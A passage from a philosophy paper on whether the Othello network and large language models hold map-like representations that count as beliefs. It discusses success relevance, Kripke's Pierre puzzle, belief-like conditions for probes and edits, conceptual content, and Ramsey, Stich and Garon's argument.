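Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the requirement of success. Someone who always aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman requires only that the information make robust behaviour possible, meaning behaviour not disrupted by small changes in conditions. He is right that a misused map is still a map, but Shea could reply that it got its content from earlier, successful uses. The two views agree about the Othello network, whose predictions are both robust and successful.

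### Is a place map about places?

Success relevance is harder to establish for language models. Llama-2's activations for place names correspond both to where the places are and to how people use the names. If the model relies only on word use, the match with geography is a by-product.

To choose between these interpretations, we need to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

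Williams decides which task a model has by looking at how it was trained. Pretraining rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the word that comes next. If people usually complete a sentence with a falsehood, pretraining rewards the model for predicting the falsehood. Developers often train chatbots further on human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and raters can penalise an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that such a chatbot can have the task of giving true answers, while a model with only pretraining has the task of predicting text.

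A model could still represent places as a means of predicting text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet people track the truth about some things. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that a system with only text as evidence could form hypotheses about what produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on the outputs of processes with hidden states. The transformers' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was.

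Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model exploits. Researchers would adjust the geometry of the model's activations to match either the facts or the patterns of word use more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. This works only if the facts and the patterns of word use differ, which they probably do. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

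The closest existing experiment moved cities' activations away from their true coordinates, but Williams notes that the researchers did not make the same kind of change for word use. They also scored the answers for truth, although the models had learned only to predict text. So the experiment does not settle whether the place map is about places.

Evidence that a model's map came from word use would not settle whether the model has beliefs about places. *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components* cites research that challenges the idea that people's mental maps depend mainly on specialised spatial processing. If people learn some of their geography from patterns in language, they can still have beliefs about places.

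We can also ask whether the Othello network's state represents a board or only which lists of moves are legal. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for positions that no legal list of moves can reach, which is easier to explain if the state corresponds to the arrangement of discs than if it corresponds to whole lists of moves. But the answer may depend on the task. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks further on new tasks, the networks tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves.

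### Two names and equivalent claims

The second step of the argument treats a proposition as a division of possible situations into two groups. If that is all a proposition is, two claims that are true in exactly the same situations express the same proposition. This seems to give people too few distinct beliefs.

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears about a city called "Londres" and comes to believe that it is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and concludes that London is not pretty. He never realises that the two names refer to the same city. Since no city can be both pretty and not pretty, the set of possible situations that fit his beliefs appears to be empty, even though he has made no mistake in logic.

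On the map view, we can say that Pierre's map has two markers for one city. In a reply to Kripke that suits this description, Lewis says that Pierre's beliefs fit a situation with two cities, a pretty one that he heard about in France and an ugly one where he now lives. This makes his beliefs consistent, but it also means that what each marker contributes to their content depends on how he came to know about the city, and is not simply London.

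Language models also encounter places with two names, such as Bombay and Mumbai. Researchers could change a model's represented location for "Bombay" and then ask it about "Mumbai". If the answers did not change, the model would seem to have two markers for the same city. Chalmers mentions a related problem with methods for editing facts in language models: the methods handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. This problem cannot arise in the Othello network, because each square has at most one symbol.

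Equivalent claims are a harder problem for maps. The claim that 1,001 is not prime (it is 7 × 11 × 13) and the claim that 2 + 2 = 4 are both true in every possible situation. On the set model they are therefore the same proposition, and anyone who believes one believes the other. Adding markers to a map does not help, because neither claim is about where anything is.

A version of this problem arises in Othello. D5 is black after the third move of every legal game that begins E3, D3, C5. So if we look only at sets of situations, a state that records just the moves and the rules already carries the information that D5 is black. But the network needs a good deal of computation to get from the moves to the board.

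To explain what this work achieves, we have to consider which information the network can readily use, as Simon did when he distinguished representations by the operations they make easy. A supporter of the set model can reasonably add that a system believes only what it can use for the task at hand without much further computation. This resembles the view that people hold information in fragments that are available for some tasks and not others. But what a system can readily use depends partly on the format of its states. We may therefore need to know that format to know which propositions the system believes, even if propositions have no sentence-like structure.

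Contents with more structure would also help with the case of Pierre, though not with arithmetic. If the content of a map-like state is a spatial structure, as Chalmers allows, a structure with two markers could differ from one with a single marker even if both fitted the same worlds.

Ignoring differences in wording is sometimes an advantage. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model should have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". A map represents both with the same arrangement, whereas a system that stores sentences has to connect the two.

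### Does the board state have the role of a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a representation in a language model to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees. They have in mind an internal "tag" that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the model's output, but we can also apply the conditions to the board state.

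Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain the model's success. Accuracy alone can mislead, because other properties may coincide with truth in the test data. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

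The Othello board state meets this condition easily, although it too involves properties that can coincide, such as "black" and "mine" on Black's turns.

Coherence requires that the model's beliefs be roughly consistent and that the method used to read individual claims also work for combinations of them. Board probes are poor at revealing inconsistency, so the best evidence of coherence is that the network trained on random games does well on tests of whether it treats equivalent games alike.

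Nobody has looked for a state that means "D5 is mine or E5 is empty", but the network does respond correctly to some complex conditions. If we edit D5 to white after E3, D3, C5, White can play F5 because it would trap E5 against D5 and also E4 against D3. The move is legal if F5 is empty and at least one such line exists. To predict legal moves, the network has to track conditions of this form, even if it has no symbols for "and" and "or".

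Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a study by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was different for negated statements. They treat this as weak evidence against uniformity in language models. The Othello network hardly tests the condition because it deals with only one subject. Chawla and colleagues' networks provide a small test, since directions for the board in one game also worked well in a variant.

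Use requires the representation to affect the output in a way that suits a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend something else. Use is hard to test in general because a belief's effect depends on what else is happening in the system. For example, a liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest person does, but says different things. Herrmann and Levinstein say that use is easier to test for an Othello board, and the editing experiments provide strong evidence of it.

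The board state does well on accuracy and use, partly meets the demand for coherence, and has little opportunity to show uniformity. It still differs from the state Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for because it has no tag for truth. A map doesn't need one, since placing a disc on it already represents the disc as being there. But a person can imagine a board, or want it to be a certain way, without believing that it is. A belief differs from these other states in the role it plays. The Othello network seems to have only one kind of board state, with no separate kind for supposing or wanting.

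On some theories of belief, it matters that a system lacks anything like wants. Goldstein and Levinstein examine five conditions on representation: carrying information, having causal effects, supporting recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirroring the structure of the world, and arising through selection. They argue that language models meet all five to a considerable degree, with the Othello network as one of their main examples. But they think belief also requires dispositions to act, and they leave open whether language models have these.

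The philosopher Robert Stalnaker explains belief and desire together. On his account, to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. The random-game network has no evident preference for winning. We could say that it wants to predict the next move, but that seems to describe its training as much as anything in the network. The championship network predicts the moves of people who want to win, but this doesn't mean that it wants to win. So on Stalnaker's account, the case that either network has beliefs is weak, even if it represents the board extremely well.

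The case for belief is stronger for agents built on language models. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents break a goal into smaller ones, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that these agents have beliefs about the code and a goal they want to achieve. But the user's prompt sets that goal, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs.

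Chalmers offers a way to avoid some of these disputes. His "generalized propositional attitudes" include states that represent how things are or set a goal, whether or not the system has a mind. He says the Othello network in effect has attitudes that model the board. This seems right, and his category is useful for explaining what a network does. But the category also covers thermostats, so calling the board state a generalized attitude does not settle whether it is a belief in the ordinary sense. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which is the real one are at least partly verbal.

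### Concepts and the ability to make new maps

A different objection is that belief requires more than the right content and role. Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue in *Mapping content* that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate are probably non-conceptual, because their structure seems to differ from that of conceptual states such as beliefs and desires. Roughly, a state is conceptual if having it requires the concepts we would use to express its content. Someone who believes that the church is north of the station needs the concept of a church, and can also use it to think that churches are often old. A rat might find its way to a place without being able to think anything else about it.

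*Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* also describes rats' maps as structured, and even compositional, but not reducible to language-like symbols. It adds that not everyone accepts that rats use these maps to navigate.

The Othello network resembles the rat in this respect. As far as anyone has shown, its representation of "mine" combines only with squares. If belief requires concepts that can combine much more freely, the network's representation of the board is not a belief, however it affects the network's predictions.

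One reply is to deny that all beliefs are conceptual. Steering by a map, as Frank Ramsey described it, does not obviously require being able to use the map's parts in other kinds of thought. A more cautious reply is that Schwartz and Fresco's conclusion concerns the maps that mammals use for navigation, so it does not follow that every state with a cartographic format is non-conceptual. Someone reading a town plan, for example, can understand the church marker using the same concept of a church that she uses elsewhere. Aguilera's view that maps can predicate also makes the difference between maps and beliefs seem smaller.

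Even a non-conceptual map could give a thinker reasons. Heck argues in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* that perceptions can be rationally related to beliefs even though their content is not conceptual. The way a cup looks can be someone's reason for taking it to be yellow. Similarly, a navigator's map might support a belief about where the church is without being that belief. This account helps less with the Othello network, where researchers have found no further state for which the map of the board serves as a reason, only the computation of the next move.

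We might also expect a believer to be able to learn about new situations. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both answer every question about those routes correctly. Each then receives reports on all 15 possible connections between places in another environment. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using its old one. No question about the first map would have revealed this difference.

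Wu applies the point to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who took the Othello experiments as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. Wu accepts that the network acquired a board representation and uses it. But the experiments do not show that the trained network could work out another game's rules from examples. This limits what we can conclude about the network's understanding, but it doesn't show that the network lacks beliefs about the current board, since a person can believe what a map shows without knowing how to make one.

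Belief may require a more modest ability to respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if the subject can change it in response to strong evidence against it. They reply that language models can change their beliefs during a conversation, even though their weights stay fixed. The Othello network also changes its board state when a new move arrives, but usually to reflect a flipped disc rather than to correct a mistake. The networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games are more relevant to Helton's condition, since a later move can show that an earlier guess about which game is being played was wrong.

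### Can beliefs act separately?

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if certain neural networks were good models of human memory, people would have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. They said we ordinarily take beliefs to be distinct states that have contents and can act separately. In their example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes the hotel is closed and the train is not running. Either belief could lead him to conclude the butler is lying, and we assume there can be a fact about which one did.

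Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The same connections helped to produce all its answers, so the researchers saw no way to pick out one part of the network as the belief that dogs have fur. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus one more. Its weights differed throughout from the first network's, and they could find no physical feature shared by both networks that would count as that belief. They concluded that if human memory works this way, ordinary talk of beliefs is badly mistaken.

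The edits to the Othello network answer part of this argument. Information about many squares is spread across each activation, yet when researchers edit the state for D5, the predicted moves change to match. So information can be distributed across a network and still have separate effects. If separate beliefs require only states with their own contents and effects, the state for D5 is a good candidate for a belief.

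Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered the reply that beliefs are patterns of activation, and objected that activations are brief while beliefs can last for years. Their objection matters little for a belief about D5, which should change whenever the disc flips, but more for lasting beliefs, which a network would have to store in its weights.

Some evidence suggests that researchers can edit those separately too. Chalmers describes a method that finds the layer of a language model most important for recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then changes that layer so that the model answers "Rome". The edited model also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it does not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changes more than one stored answer, but less than we would expect from changing a person's belief.

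The difference between the two small networks is less troubling, because two people can share a belief without sharing a physical feature if each has some state that plays the same role. Similarly, two Othello networks could use different directions to represent that D5 is black. Chalmers argues more broadly that a system can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture is not built around them.

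Testing the Clouseau example takes more than editing one belief. When White can play F5 both because of D5 and because of D3, changing either disc alone leaves the move legal. A correct prediction after each edit would show that the network can use either line, but not which one it used before the edits. To determine that, researchers would have to interfere with the processes that detect each line. When the study of rule-based neurons did something similar, the effects were usually incomplete, so the network may often rely on several processes at once.

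A map theorist can explain Clouseau's reasoning without giving him separate beliefs. His map shows both a closed hotel and an idle railway, but a process that reads the map may use only one of those regions. Similarly, even if a visitor's whole map causes her to turn left, we can still explain the turn by her belief about the church, because she would have turned right if the map had put the church on the other side. Moving the market would have made no difference. On this account, citing a particular belief identifies what an action depended on, and the belief need not be a separate inner item.

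This is a good defence of Lewis's view, on which no part of the map is just large enough to be a single belief. But the editing experiments do not support that view in particular. The direction for D5 represents little more than that D5 belongs to the player about to move, and researchers can change it without changing how the surrounding squares are represented. If the board state is a map, it is more like a mosaic, with one replaceable tile for each square, than like the map of Collingwood and Fitzroy. So the best evidence against Ramsey, Stich and Garon is also evidence that the network is less like the map Lewis had in mind.
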